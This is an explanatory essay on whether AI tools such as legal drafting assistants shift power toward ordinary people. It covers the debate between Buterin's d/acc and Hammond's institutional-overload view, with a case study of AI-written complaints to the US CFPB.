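# AI capabilities that spread power across many actors

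## What it means for an AI capability to spread power

Artificial intelligence (AI) can draft a legal complaint, check a minister's statistics or summarise what a thousand residents think of a new road. This work used to require a lawyer, a researcher or a paid organiser, whom governments and large companies could afford but most individuals could not. Some AI capabilities might therefore strengthen ordinary people and small organisations against concentrated actors, meaning governments, large companies or small groups that hold far more money, information or legal force than those they deal with. Some supporters of this idea want developers to build these capabilities before more dangerous ones, a policy called differential development.

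Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and answer questions, as chatbots do. An AI agent also takes actions for its user, such as filing a complaint or negotiating a refund. The definition of an agent in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, includes working with little or no human oversight. One person can therefore run many agents at once. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available to download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable AI.

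In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025), an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, puts a good deal of weight on whether people can run a model themselves. Stanley borrows George Orwell's distinction between tanks, which favour despots because they are complex and expensive, and muskets, which are democratic weapons. In 2022 LLMs looked to Stanley like tanks. By 2025 more companies could build them, and useful models had become small enough to run on a personal computer, so Stanley saw some hope that LLMs would turn out to be muskets. Stanley adds that design can undo a technology's tendencies. For example, photocopiers helped dissidents spread forbidden texts until manufacturers added marks that trace a page to its machine.

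Cheapness settles less than the musket comparison suggests, though. The strong can buy muskets too, and they can buy more of them.

### Power and relative gain

Power here means the ability to get one's way against others whose interests conflict with one's own. A party can have this ability without visibly using it. If tenants have so much to lose by complaining that none ever complains about the heating, the landlord has power over them even though there is no dispute to observe.

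People also use "power" to mean the ability to get things done. A chatbot that halves the time it takes to write a letter gives everyone more power in this sense, but it may not change the balance in any conflict. That balance shifts when one party makes a relative gain, meaning that its position improves compared with its opponent's.

Relative gains can also fade. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe citizens who use AI to write to government agencies and agencies that use AI to get through the letters. They call this an arms race and expect any advantage to be temporary. That seems right when both sides need the same thing from AI. Often they don't, and then the same access can help one side much more than the other.

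### A tenant, a landlord and a free drafting tool

Take a tenant whose heating failed for part of the winter, and a landlord with 500 flats. On the same morning, both get a free AI tool that drafts letters and court forms. The sums that follow are illustrative.

The tenant has a two-in-three chance of winning $900 in court, so her claim is worth $600 on average. Without the tool, preparing it costs her $700 in legal fees and unpaid leave. She would lose money on average by suing, and the landlord knows this, so she gets nothing. With the tool, her cost drops to $100. The landlord's cost of answering her also drops, from $100 to $20. It was already low because the landlord had a salaried manager and a folder of templates.

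Now her threat to sue is credible. She should accept any settlement above $500, which is $600 minus her costs. The landlord should pay anything up to $620, the $600 it expects to lose plus the $20 it would spend on a defence. If they split the difference, she gets $560. Both sides received the same tool, but she gained $560 at the landlord's expense because the cost of drafting had kept her from suing.

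Suppose instead that the tenant is a paralegal who could always have prepared the claim for $150. The landlord's cost is $100 as before, and the tool saves each of them $50. Write *E* for the expected award, *t* for the tenant's cost of going to court and *l* for the landlord's. An even split then gives the tenant

*E* + (*l* − *t*)/2, as long as *t* is smaller than *E*.

That comes to $575 both before and after the tool, since taking the same amount off *t* and *l* leaves the difference between them unchanged. Both sides have saved some work, but neither has gained an advantage over the other.

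The tool can help the weaker side in two ways. It can bring *t* below *E*, which makes a grievance worth pursuing, or it can cut the weaker side's costs by more than the stronger side's. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the second way: parties with higher litigation costs may have to accept smaller settlements, especially against an opponent with a lawyer, and AI advice could narrow the gap early in a dispute. The formula probably overstates what a poor tenant would get, because it treats both sides as equally able to bear a loss, and a tenant who can't risk another $100 will settle for less than $500.

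The dispute so far has been between two people. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, uses a similar scenario: Julia uses generative AI to draft a complaint about a water leak, and Alex, who was slow to repair the pipe, consults an AI tool about his side. But a landlord with 500 flats can use the tool for a dispute over each one.

Suppose the landlord wants to deduct $80 for cleaning from each deposit when a tenancy ends. Documenting the charge used to cost $90 in staff time per flat, so it never made the deduction. With the tool, the paperwork costs $5. Over 500 tenancies, the landlord clears $37,500 if nobody objects. Each tenant can use the tool to object, but the evening's work and the court fee come to $100, more than the $80 they could recover. A hundred of them object anyway, out of annoyance, and half of those win. The landlord still keeps $80 from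 450 people, and after paying for the paperwork and spending $20 to answer each objection, it is $31,500 ahead.

At $560 a settlement, 57 tenants would have to bring heating claims before the landlord was worse off than without the tool. Whether the tool spreads power in that building therefore depends on the kinds of disputes there. It favours tenants who have large claims they hadn't brought because of drafting costs, but it also favours a landlord who can repeat small charges across hundreds of people.

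Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) offers a theory of this asymmetry. It divides the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who go often. Repeat players are usually larger and have economies of scale. They also write the standard contract and require the deposit, so the other side has to bring the claim. They can risk losing individual cases to gain more over a long series, and they can settle cases that might set a bad precedent while fighting those likely to set a good one. A drafting tool does little to reduce most of these advantages. For example, the tenant with her new $100 claim is still arguing over a lease that the landlord wrote.

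Galanter offered the essay as conjecture. In *A Classic at 25*, a comment on the essay and the research that followed it, Richard Lempert objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing was important in litigation, and that it was still unclear whether the "haves" come out ahead in court. The landlord's advantage in the example is therefore a possibility to check for in real cases rather than assume.

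### Four families of capability

Drafting is one of several obstacles. The capabilities people usually propose fall into four groups, each meant to provide something that a person without staff or money lacks.

- Legal and bureaucratic help removes the cost of finding out which rule applies and putting a claim into the form an institution will accept.
- Privacy and counter-surveillance tools remove some of a person's exposure to watchers who can collect and link data about them, and can let the person find out who is watching.
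- Fact-checking tools remove the hours and expertise it takes to test a claim made by someone with a press office or a very large audience.
- Aids to deliberation and coordination remove the cost of finding others with the same problem, working out what they all want and acting together.

Coordination may matter most in the landlord's building. No tenant acting alone has reason to spend $100 fighting over $80, but the 500 tenants together have $40,000 at stake and could prepare one argument for everybody, which would make them something like a repeat player themselves. Galanter makes a similar point in a footnote about rent strikers, who can threaten to swamp a court with demands for jury trials, but only if they coordinate well enough to act on a larger scale.

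Each of these families is dual use, meaning its tools serve harmful ends as readily as good ones, or the strong as readily as the weak. People in AI safety usually associate the term with research that could also help someone build a weapon, but here it matters more that the tools can help the strong as much as the weak. The deposit letters are already an example, and they involve no crime or malice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) similarly suggests that debt buyers, firms that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them, may use AI to file lawsuits at higher rates.

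### Checked, clogged or misused

Advocates of these tools hope that spreading them will check the stronger party, so that it does something it would otherwise have refused to do, such as repairing a boiler, correcting a record or paying. In law, what a complainant or claimant wins is called relief, and it is easy to confuse obtaining relief with complaining. *The New Pro Se* (2026), on people who sue without a lawyer, distinguishes getting into the court system from being able to obtain meaningful relief there. A tool that produces more complaints has widened access to drafting, but not necessarily to relief.

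The same paper gives two reasons against dismissing the complaints that fail. Being heard has some value even to a person who loses, and if the share of successful claims holds steady while the number of claims rises, more people win. Counting court victories also misses power that works without open conflict. For example, a landlord who expects cheap, well-drafted claims may fix the heating before anyone sues.

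A tool can also overload the institution that decides between the parties. Every court, regulator and complaints office has a handling capacity, the number of claims, complaints or comments it can consider properly in a given time. Suppose a housing court can hear 40 cases a week and receives 35. If the drafting tool raises that to 60, the backlog grows by 20 cases a week. After 50 weeks it reaches 1,000 cases, and a new claimant waits 25 weeks.

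Schneier and Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (2026) that many institutions had unintentionally relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) notes that researchers use terms such as "sludge", "red tape" and "ordeals" for the effort that institutions demand of the public. Some of that effort is deliberate. When that effort disappears, an institution has to ration its attention in some other way or expand its capacity. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* proposes one way to expand capacity, an assistant that checks debt cases against the legal requirements and flags likely errors for court staff.

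If court capacity does not rise, the queue hurts some parties more than others. Galanter argued that an overloaded court reduces the value of winning by delaying it, and pushes officials towards routine processing and rules that discourage claims. The overload also protects whoever already holds the money. Our tenant needs her $560 this winter, while the landlord can comfortably wait 25 weeks. The delay can therefore cancel much of the benefit she got from the drafting tool.

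The remaining possibility is new misuse, where someone uses the tool for fraud, harassment or some other harm that used to take too much work. Schneier and Sanders give the example of lobbyists who generate piles of letters and pass them off as the views of separate citizens. The same software helps a real citizen write to a legislator. They argue that the difference between the two cases is the power relation between the parties.

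These outcomes can occur together. In a single month the tenant could win her settlement, the court's queue could grow by 80 cases, and a different tenant could file a claim supported by AI-generated photographs of mould. Reporting only one of these outcomes would leave out part of the tool's effect.

### Wide use and a wide say

All of this concerns who gets to use AI. Companies often call wide use "democratising AI", but the phrase has other meanings too. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies four: spreading the use of AI, the work of developing it, the profits from it, or its governance, meaning influence over decisions about how companies build, release and restrict it.

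A tenant who gets an AI drafting tool can now use it, but she has no say over what it costs, which questions it will answer or whether its maker sells landlords a faster version. She and her landlord both depend on that maker.

Wide use and wide governance can conflict. Seger and colleagues mention complaint-writing tools that could help people with little education or a weak grasp of the language, which they plainly regard as a benefit. They also describe AI tools for drug discovery, which would greatly help a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers but which others could repurpose to find new toxins. If the public had a real say, it might well vote to restrict such a tool, and wide governance would then lead to narrower use. For this reason, *Democratising AI* treats wide use as "not inherently good" and gives governance precedence. On this view, making a tool available to everyone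 has democratic value only if the people it affects would choose that.

Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its model on the ground that no unelected central body should control so powerful a technology. Anyone who can run a model at home does escape one kind of control, and Stanley's hope for muskets rests on the same idea. But as Seger and colleagues point out, Mostaque's argument doesn't cover who should decide whether to publish. A single company made that decision on everyone's behalf. The paper's suggestions for giving more people a say include ordinary legislation, bodies that bring companies and civil society together, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, who have a stronger claim to speak for the public than volunteers do.

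## Why some want these capabilities built first, and why others expect disorder

Distrust of central control also motivates the widely read essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), in which Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, argues for building protective tools early. He named the idea d/acc. "Acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Like other supporters of differential development, Buterin wants engineers to speed up technologies that protect people, but he adds that the protection shouldn't depend on a central authority.

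A few months earlier, in the essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, had argued that spreading powerful AI widely could weaken the institutions that keep people free.

### Buterin's case for defences without a centre

Buterin believes technology has done far more good than harm and that delaying it does harm. But the profit motive doesn't reliably lead people to develop the technologies that do good. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. People can therefore choose which technologies to develop, and Buterin favours those that make defence easier relative to attack.

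"Attack" here means acting against other people's interests in a way they feel they need to react to, so it includes scams and hacking as well as invasion. Easy defence saves lives and money directly, and Buterin thinks it also keeps societies free. Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its cantons and puts major decisions to referendums, survived political pressure partly because of its mountains. Terrain also helped the highland peoples of Zomia, a region of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. The opposite kind of government developed on the open Eurasian steppe. Buterin explains in the follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), that where defence is hard, people are likely to fight until the strongest party rules everyone.

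Buterin's second reason is that groups without a centre handle punishment badly. One example comes from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donors decide how to divide a pool of money among public projects. In one round, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin proposed letting participants pay $1 to cut a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". Buterin observes that even very democratic organisations often leave decisions about punishment to a central board. With good defences, fewer of these decisions are needed. If people have tools that detect scams and falsehoods, they have less reason to fight over censorship, and if computers are harder to break into, governments have less reason to violate people's privacy while chasing hackers.

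Buterin objects to relying on a powerful protector for defence instead, because AI removes the old limits on what such a protector can do. Rulers used to have limited attention, so their opponents could regroup in distant places, as in the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Software that interprets surveillance footage doesn't have that limit. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin said that the Russian authorities let protests go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify those who came, and knock on their doors at night days or months later.

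The 2025 essay also describes the risks of adopting only part of the programme. Spreading technology without favouring defence may prevent the particular dictatorship its supporters fear, but attacks stay easy, so there is still a risk of either a catastrophe or a protector who takes over for good. Centralising defence makes the centre itself dangerous. One of Buterin's examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Slowing everything down can work for a while in some areas, but eventually whoever cheats gets ahead.

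### The tools Buterin names

Buterin divides digital defence by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber-defence covers computer break-ins, where they usually can agree, and info-defence covers the spread of contested claims, where they often can't.

The main tool for privacy is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For example, you could use your passport to prove your citizenship without revealing who you are. A website could then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting names. By late 2023, thousands of people had used Zupass, an app that uses these proofs, for their tickets to an Ethereum conference.

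The information tools include prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices estimate how likely each one is. Another is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on X (formerly Twitter) if users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction. A third, pol.is, looks for points of agreement between groups that disagree about a lot. Buterin admits to "shoehorning" some of these tools into the category of defence, since they help well-meaning people agree instead of protecting them from anyone.

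Little of this is AI in a strict sense. The main use of AI is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's device, so that no company sees what it handles. The 2025 essay describes a fictional one in 2042 that picks safe restaurants during an outbreak, using air-quality data that thousands of people share without giving up their privacy. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Buterin described a present-day attempt that was only a starting point, and warned readers not to copy it and assume it was secure. The need for such an assistant had grown because AI had just moved from answering questions to carrying out long tasks with hundreds of tools, which lets an assistant see much more of its user's private business.

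Buterin's lists omit help with legal claims and complaints, although this is the most obvious use of an LLM against a landlord or an insurer.

### Whom AI will empower

Stanley, the civil liberties analyst who compared LLMs to tanks and muskets, thinks the broader question "Who will AI empower?" matters more for ordinary people's freedom than whether the US or China wins an AI race or whether AI reaches human level.

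Stanley's worst case could happen without further progress in AI. If a handful of companies run the models that everyone uses, they can filter what people learn, watch what they ask and refuse to serve some of them. Stanley points to the credit card industry, which already blocks payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists whom officials dislike. In the better case, people can choose among many models, and a reporter or citizen can use them to search more government records than anyone could read. The political theorist Langdon Winner makes the same point about energy. Nuclear plants are complex and dangerous, so they need hierarchy and tight security, while people can run solar panels on a small scale without either.

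Stanley suggests tracking whether people can run models themselves, how much it costs to train a model people want to use, and how healthy open-source research is. Stanley doesn't say which tools developers should build first. But if a technology's design affects whom it favours, developers have a reason to think about this before everyone depends on their products.

### Does "defensive" imply "decentralised"?

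A musket would satisfy Orwell's test because ordinary people can own one. It would only half satisfy Buterin's, because it is a weapon, and a country full of muskets isn't obviously safer from attack. Castles are among the most defensive buildings, but they helped lords dominate the people outside. Buterin recognises this, and says d/acc means defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". The Swiss example suggests that easy defence helps free societies survive, which is a much weaker claim than saying every defensive tool strengthens the weak.

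Defence also protects whoever already holds the thing in dispute. The tenant whose heating failed could get $560 in a settlement, but that money is in the landlord's account. Suing for it fits Buterin's definition of an attack, since a lawsuit goes against the landlord's interests and demands a response. The tool that drafts her claim counts as defensive only if the landlord attacked first by leaving her in the cold, and people go to court because they disagree about who wronged whom. A strict programme of defence therefore suits people who want to keep something, such as their privacy, better than people who are trying to get something back.

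Buterin doesn't assume that protective technology will spread power by itself. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that at the end of 2025 he urged every serious project to plan how it will stop power from concentrating inside it. He also doubts that an even spread of advanced AI would stay even. If every AI doubles in strength each year, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, but if stronger AIs also improve faster, a small lead keeps growing.

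In the extreme case, Buterin accepts some central control. Critics in AI safety had objected that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is only a few years away, nobody will finish the defences in time. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against the 2023 essay and offered two stopgaps. The first is legal liability for the harm AI does. The second, if liability isn't enough, is to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could carry a lock that needs new signatures each week from three international bodies. The lock would apply to everyone, including armies, which is an advantage over a ban with exemptions. But the three bodies would still hold fairly strong central power, because they could switch off most of the world's AI hardware.

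### Why Hammond expects disorder

Hammond opens by imagining that everyone could suddenly get cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. Some uses would be wonderful, such as noticing a lump on a friend's thyroid. But nobody would have any privacy, and asking people to leave the glasses at home would fail, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Society could get used to nudity, line its walls and underwear with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is already a version of the glasses, since it can identify people by their gait or work out what they type from the sound of the keys.

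In the second essay, Hammond explains institutions using the economist Ronald Coase's account of why companies exist. When finding contractors, bargaining with them and checking their work is expensive, a business does better to hire and supervise staff. Governments save on similar costs. The people who breathe a factory's smoke could in principle each negotiate with the owner, but taxing the smoke is much cheaper. The size and shape of government therefore depend on the costs of bargaining and monitoring, both of which AI is likely to change dramatically.

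Hammond's historical evidence comes from the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let them separate the effect of better monitoring from the effects of other changes. They found that politicians' growing ability to monitor distant officials was an important reason the bureaucracy grew.

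Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, even though that finding alone would suggest that AI enlarges the state. He expects this because private users adopt AI much faster, and because constitutions stop governments from using it in ways that remain open to companies. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, for example, the Fifth Amendment would still protect an American defendant from self-incrimination, but an employer could secretly film staff and analyse their faces. US law limits lie-detector tests at work, but Hammond expects such recordings to make that law unenforceable.

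This is probably the weakest step in the argument. A government can sometimes buy or subpoena data it isn't allowed to collect itself, so what companies learn about people may still strengthen the state.

In the third essay, which he presents as informed speculation, Hammond imagines the next two decades in the US if government barely adapts. Around 2030, AI lobbyists flood Congress with emails. Between 2032 and 2035, some agencies suffer what amounts to a denial-of-service attack, receiving more requests than they can answer. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which begin to sort disputes by type. People take more civil and commercial cases to private arbitration, where AI judges rule in an afternoon.

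Hammond uses ride-hailing as a precedent. In markets like New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, by Hammond's figures, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing companies. In the future Hammond describes, private services are often better than the public ones they replace. But companies don't have to respect people's rights the way governments do, and by the 2040s some of them are as powerful as today's nation states. Much of the power that government loses goes to other concentrated actors. This does little to help a tenant who can't get a court date and has to accept whatever arbitrator the lease names.

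### The narrow corridor

Hammond expects that governments will be tempted to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. China had already drafted rules in 2023 that would require user verification for chatbots and ban content that subverts state power.

Hammond explains why both decay and clampdown are dangerous using the "narrow corridor", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for the space between despotism and anarchy. Liberty requires a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society strong enough to restrain it. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and can't protect its citizens if society is too strong. A country stays in the corridor only while state and society develop together.

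Hammond's example complicates Buterin's argument. Switzerland and Afghanistan both have mountains and clans. Swiss institutions hold the autonomous cantons together, whereas Afghanistan's hills sheltered insurgents and its weak state allowed the Taliban to supply order. Mountains can protect a free society that already has working institutions, but they don't seem to produce those institutions.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. "Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Under a "despotic Leviathan", the state uses AGI to watch and control people. Under an "absent Leviathan", individuals and private groups gain from AGI faster than the state does, until it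 can no longer govern. They think the corridor between these outcomes is narrow because state and society both keep trying to expand, and because the right balance varies by country, so other countries can't simply copy Switzerland's.

Bullock and colleagues also describe a "legibility arms race", in which AI could make people both easier and harder for governments to regulate. Legibility is the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how easily a government can measure something, and a government can regulate only what it can measure. AI makes people more legible when it analyses every camera feed in real time, but less legible when it helps them build intricate finances or synthetic identities, or when billions of AI agents generate more activity than officials can follow.

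A government that wins that race can become oppressive without passing new laws. In 2022, US regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time, and the law is bearable because police seldom enforce it. Software made every case visible to the regulator. If AI made human drivers' violations equally visible, a rule that people had lived with for decades would become much harsher.

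### Faulty tools or slow institutions

Hammond says the series is not an argument for pausing AI, and suggests that speeding up defensive AI may be the best hope. Bullock and colleagues praise Community Notes and recommend privacy tools and large-scale deliberation platforms, which is close to Buterin's own list. The disagreement is mainly over whether such tools can keep people free if public institutions don't also improve.

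The overload part of Hammond's argument depends on a difference between two speeds, which some invented numbers can show. Suppose an office receives 800 complaints a month and has a handling capacity of 1,000. Because of AI drafting, complaints grow by 50% a year, while capacity grows by 10%. The office falls behind after *t* years, where

800 × 1.5^*t* = 1,000 × 1.1^*t*.

That takes a little under nine months. If a law restricted the tools so that complaints grew by only 25% a year, the office would fall behind after about 21 months. If the office adopted AI itself and its capacity also grew by 50% a year, it would never fall behind.

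This part of the argument is mostly a criticism of slow institutions. Hammond's remedies fit this reading, since he wants governments to adopt AI, give up the functions it makes obsolete and work out a new social contract. But making government faster also has dangers. Some of the delay comes from hearings and judicial review, which protect the people who complain. An office with software that can read every complaint could also use much the same software to monitor those people.

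Hammond worries that if developers publish models that help attackers before anyone has built defences, a frightened public may accept the surveillance state that open-source advocates fear most. A few attackers would be enough, since the 19 hijackers of 2001 changed airport security for everybody. This is a good reason to be careful with a model that can help design a weapon, but a much weaker argument against a tool that drafts complaints, where the main danger is the volume of complaints.

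### What each side should expect to see

If the case for building these capabilities first is right, people should win relief they would previously have gone without, and companies should stop practices they used to get away with. Privacy tools should keep people hidden even from watchers with far larger budgets. Readers and residents should be able to settle more disputes over facts and plans among themselves, which Buterin's argument implies should reduce demand for censorship and surveillance.

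If Hammond is right, queues will form at courts and agencies, which will then start rationing access, perhaps by sorting cases, raising fees, checking identities or restricting AI-written filings. People who can afford private alternatives will move to them. New kinds of fraud and exposure will also appear, and officials will cite them to justify controls on everyone. Bullock and colleagues give reason to expect another sign of trouble, that authorities will adopt AI successfully and begin punishing small infractions they used to ignore.

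Some evidence will fit either side. An identity check at a complaints office could be a clampdown or a sensible adjustment, depending on whether people with genuine grievances still get through and how long they wait. Hammond placed the overwhelmed courts in the early 2030s, so a court that still runs smoothly in 2026 doesn't refute the argument, and one that is already swamped means the trouble came early. The optimists have less reason to ask for patience, at least about legal help, because cheap drafting should help some people win relief soon after they start using it.

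## Complaints against US credit bureaus written with AI

Complaints about financial companies in the United States are a good way to test whether easier drafting with AI helps people win relief, because a federal regulator has logged millions of them along with each company's reply. The records cover the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the years that followed, when the number of complaints rose sharply and the regulator cut back on enforcement.

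### How a complaint works

The regulator is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the complaints it receives are about credit reports. Three companies known as credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders, landlords and employers. Nobody can opt out. A person with an error on her file can't take her business elsewhere, because the bureaus' customers are the buyers of these records.

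The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people dispute an error directly with the credit bureau. They can also complain to the CFPB, using a form that lets them name up to four companies. The CFPB forwards a separate complaint to each company, which has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first.

Each company labels its own response to a complaint, and the CFPB doesn't decide who is right. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) defines the labels. A company can close a complaint with monetary relief, with other verifiable relief such as a corrected report, or "with explanation" if it offers neither. It can also give an administrative response, for example if it suspects fraud or thinks an unauthorised third party sent the complaint. In credit reporting, relief almost always means a change to the file. In 2025, companies closed 40% of credit reporting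 complaints with non-monetary relief and 0.02% with monetary relief.

The complaint process had some force because the CFPB could fine companies and take them to court. The CFPB also published the complaints, including each person's own account of the problem (the "narrative") if they agreed.

### What AI did for complaints up to 2024

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, studied 1,134,512 of these narratives, about all kinds of financial products, from March 2015 to March 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-written if a commercial detection program put the likelihood that an LLM wrote it at 99% or more. Almost no complaints met that threshold before ChatGPT was released, but 9.8% did by March 2024. At first, use grew fastest in zip codes where many residents speak a language other than English at home.

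After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief to 49.3% of the AI-written complaints, compared with 39.9% of those that the program scored at 5% or below. That gap doesn't prove that AI helped, because the people who used it early may have been better organised or had better cases.

Shin and colleagues addressed this problem with instrumental variables. An instrument makes a person more likely to use an LLM but does not otherwise affect whether the company grants relief. If relief varies with the instrument, AI use should be the reason. Their two instruments were the share of a zip code's households with internet access and the share of its residents who speak a language other than English at home, both from survey data that predate ChatGPT.

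The calculation has two stages. The first uses the instruments and a list of controls to predict how likely each complaint is to be AI-written. The gap between this prediction and what the writer actually did, called the residual, stands for everything unmeasured that pushed the person towards AI or away from it. The second stage estimates

chance of relief = *b* × (AI-written) + *c* × (residual) + controls.

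The residual should absorb hidden differences between people, leaving *b* as the effect of AI. The controls include the date, state, product and type of problem, local income and education, and a numerical summary of what each complaint is about. Shin and colleagues estimate *b* at 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

Shin and colleagues' estimate of *c* was slightly negative, meaning that people whose unmeasured traits inclined them to use AI would have been less likely than average to get relief without it (negative selection). They conclude that LLMs may act as an "equalizer", which is encouraging for anyone who feared that the tools would mainly help people who already wrote well.

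### Weak points in the estimate

The instruments have to affect relief only through AI, but they could also affect it in other ways. For example, internet access makes it easier for a household to check its credit file and gather documents. Shin and colleagues tested whether the instruments predicted relief between January 2017 and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and found no significant link. An earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025), reported a marginally significant link for internet access, with a test that didn't control for each complaint's content.

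This test also can't detect anything else that began to affect complaints after 2022. For example, credit repair firms charge people to challenge bad entries on their credit reports. If these firms expanded in the same neighbourhoods where AI use was growing, the calculation could count some of their work as an effect of AI.

The size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The main estimate in the 2025 version was 10.3 points, but one alternative model in its appendix gave almost 30. Another check covered the 200 companies that received the most complaints and compared each complaint only with others against the same company. The effect was then about 60% smaller on the model's own scale, or roughly 4 points. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from AI-written complaints going to companies that granted relief more readily.

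These results all depend on the program that detects AI text. Shin and colleagues tested it on 100 complaints from before ChatGPT and on copies of them edited by ChatGPT. The originals had a median score of 0.38 out of 100, and the edited copies had a median of 99.69. But a quarter of the edited copies scored below 96, so the 99% threshold missed at least that many. A second detector agreed with the first 94.1% of the time, but high agreement was likely anyway, because people wrote most of the complaints in that sample without AI, and two detectors that usually label text as human will usually agree. The second detector also flagged about 3% of complaints from before ChatGPT.

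Random errors of this kind would probably make the measured effect too small. Systematic errors are a bigger worry, because detectors flag predictable, repetitive wording, which a credit repair firm's template might also contain. Even a perfect detector couldn't show whether the consumer had used the AI or a firm had used it for them.

The complaint records also leave open the possibility that AI drew in new people whose cases differed from the usual ones. Shin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, with 1,010 participants in total, that changed only the presentation of each complaint and kept the facts the same. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a living. Each read five complaints, some in their original wording and some edited by ChatGPT, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation.

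In the first experiment, using ChatGPT to make the complaints clearer, more coherent or more professional raised their ratings by 0.31 points. The increase was 0.32 in the second experiment, whose participants had worked in finance, but fell to 0.17 in the third, where the edits did not lengthen the complaints. A pilot study gave some reason to trust these ratings, since participants gave higher ratings to past complaints that had won money, though only by about half a point.

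Giving away imaginary money costs nothing, so the effect could be smaller in a real complaints department. Still, the experiments make it much more believable that better writing helps when a person reads the complaint.

The study compares complainants with each other, so the benefit it finds isn't quite the one that the tenant with the broken heating got from her landlord. If a company has a fixed budget for redress, a well-written complaint might succeed in place of a badly written one, without the company conceding any more overall. Shin and colleagues recognise part of this risk, and suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. They also expect companies to change their policies as AI-written complaints become common. Their data end in March 2024, before most of the growth in complaints.

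### From 150,000 complaints to over five million

The CFPB received a little over 150,000 complaints about credit reporting and similar consumer reports in 2019, and about 5.8 million in 2025. The number of people complaining was lower, because someone with one wrong entry may complain about all three credit bureaus and the lender, and some people complain repeatedly.

The CFPB attributes the increase to several overlapping causes:

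- Credit repair firms use the complaint process as a business tool.
- Social media influencers encourage their followers to file complaints.
- People have adopted AI tools that may act as their agents.
- New businesses try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information.

These factors are hard to separate because they overlap. An influencer can recommend a chatbot, and a credit repair firm can use one to write a thousand letters. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also described more people using the complaint process, more of them returning, and more complaints in each session.

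The CFPB hasn't quantified any of these causes, but its language about AI became harsher within a few months. In December 2025 it wrote that LLMs and AI agents "only further complicate this area", and by March 2026 it was writing that they "empower bad actors to flood the system".

Complaints of all kinds to the CFPB rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else started the increase. They reached 1.66 million in 2023 and then roughly doubled in each of the next two years. In 2024 the total rose by 1.53 million to 3.19 million. If AI wrote 9.8% of that year's complaints, it wrote about 312,000. Even if none of those people would have complained without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The true share could be higher, since the detector misses some AI-written complaints and AI use was still growing. The study can't be used to estimate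 AI's effect in 2025, when the total grew by another 3.4 million.

It is just as unclear how many complaints are bogus. Companies returned about 470,000 in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, made more than 90% of those returns. If fraud were that common, the other two bureaus should have noticed more of it. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the CFPB and a House subcommittee had found the bureaus' systems for spotting third parties so broad that the bureaus dismissed legitimate concerns.

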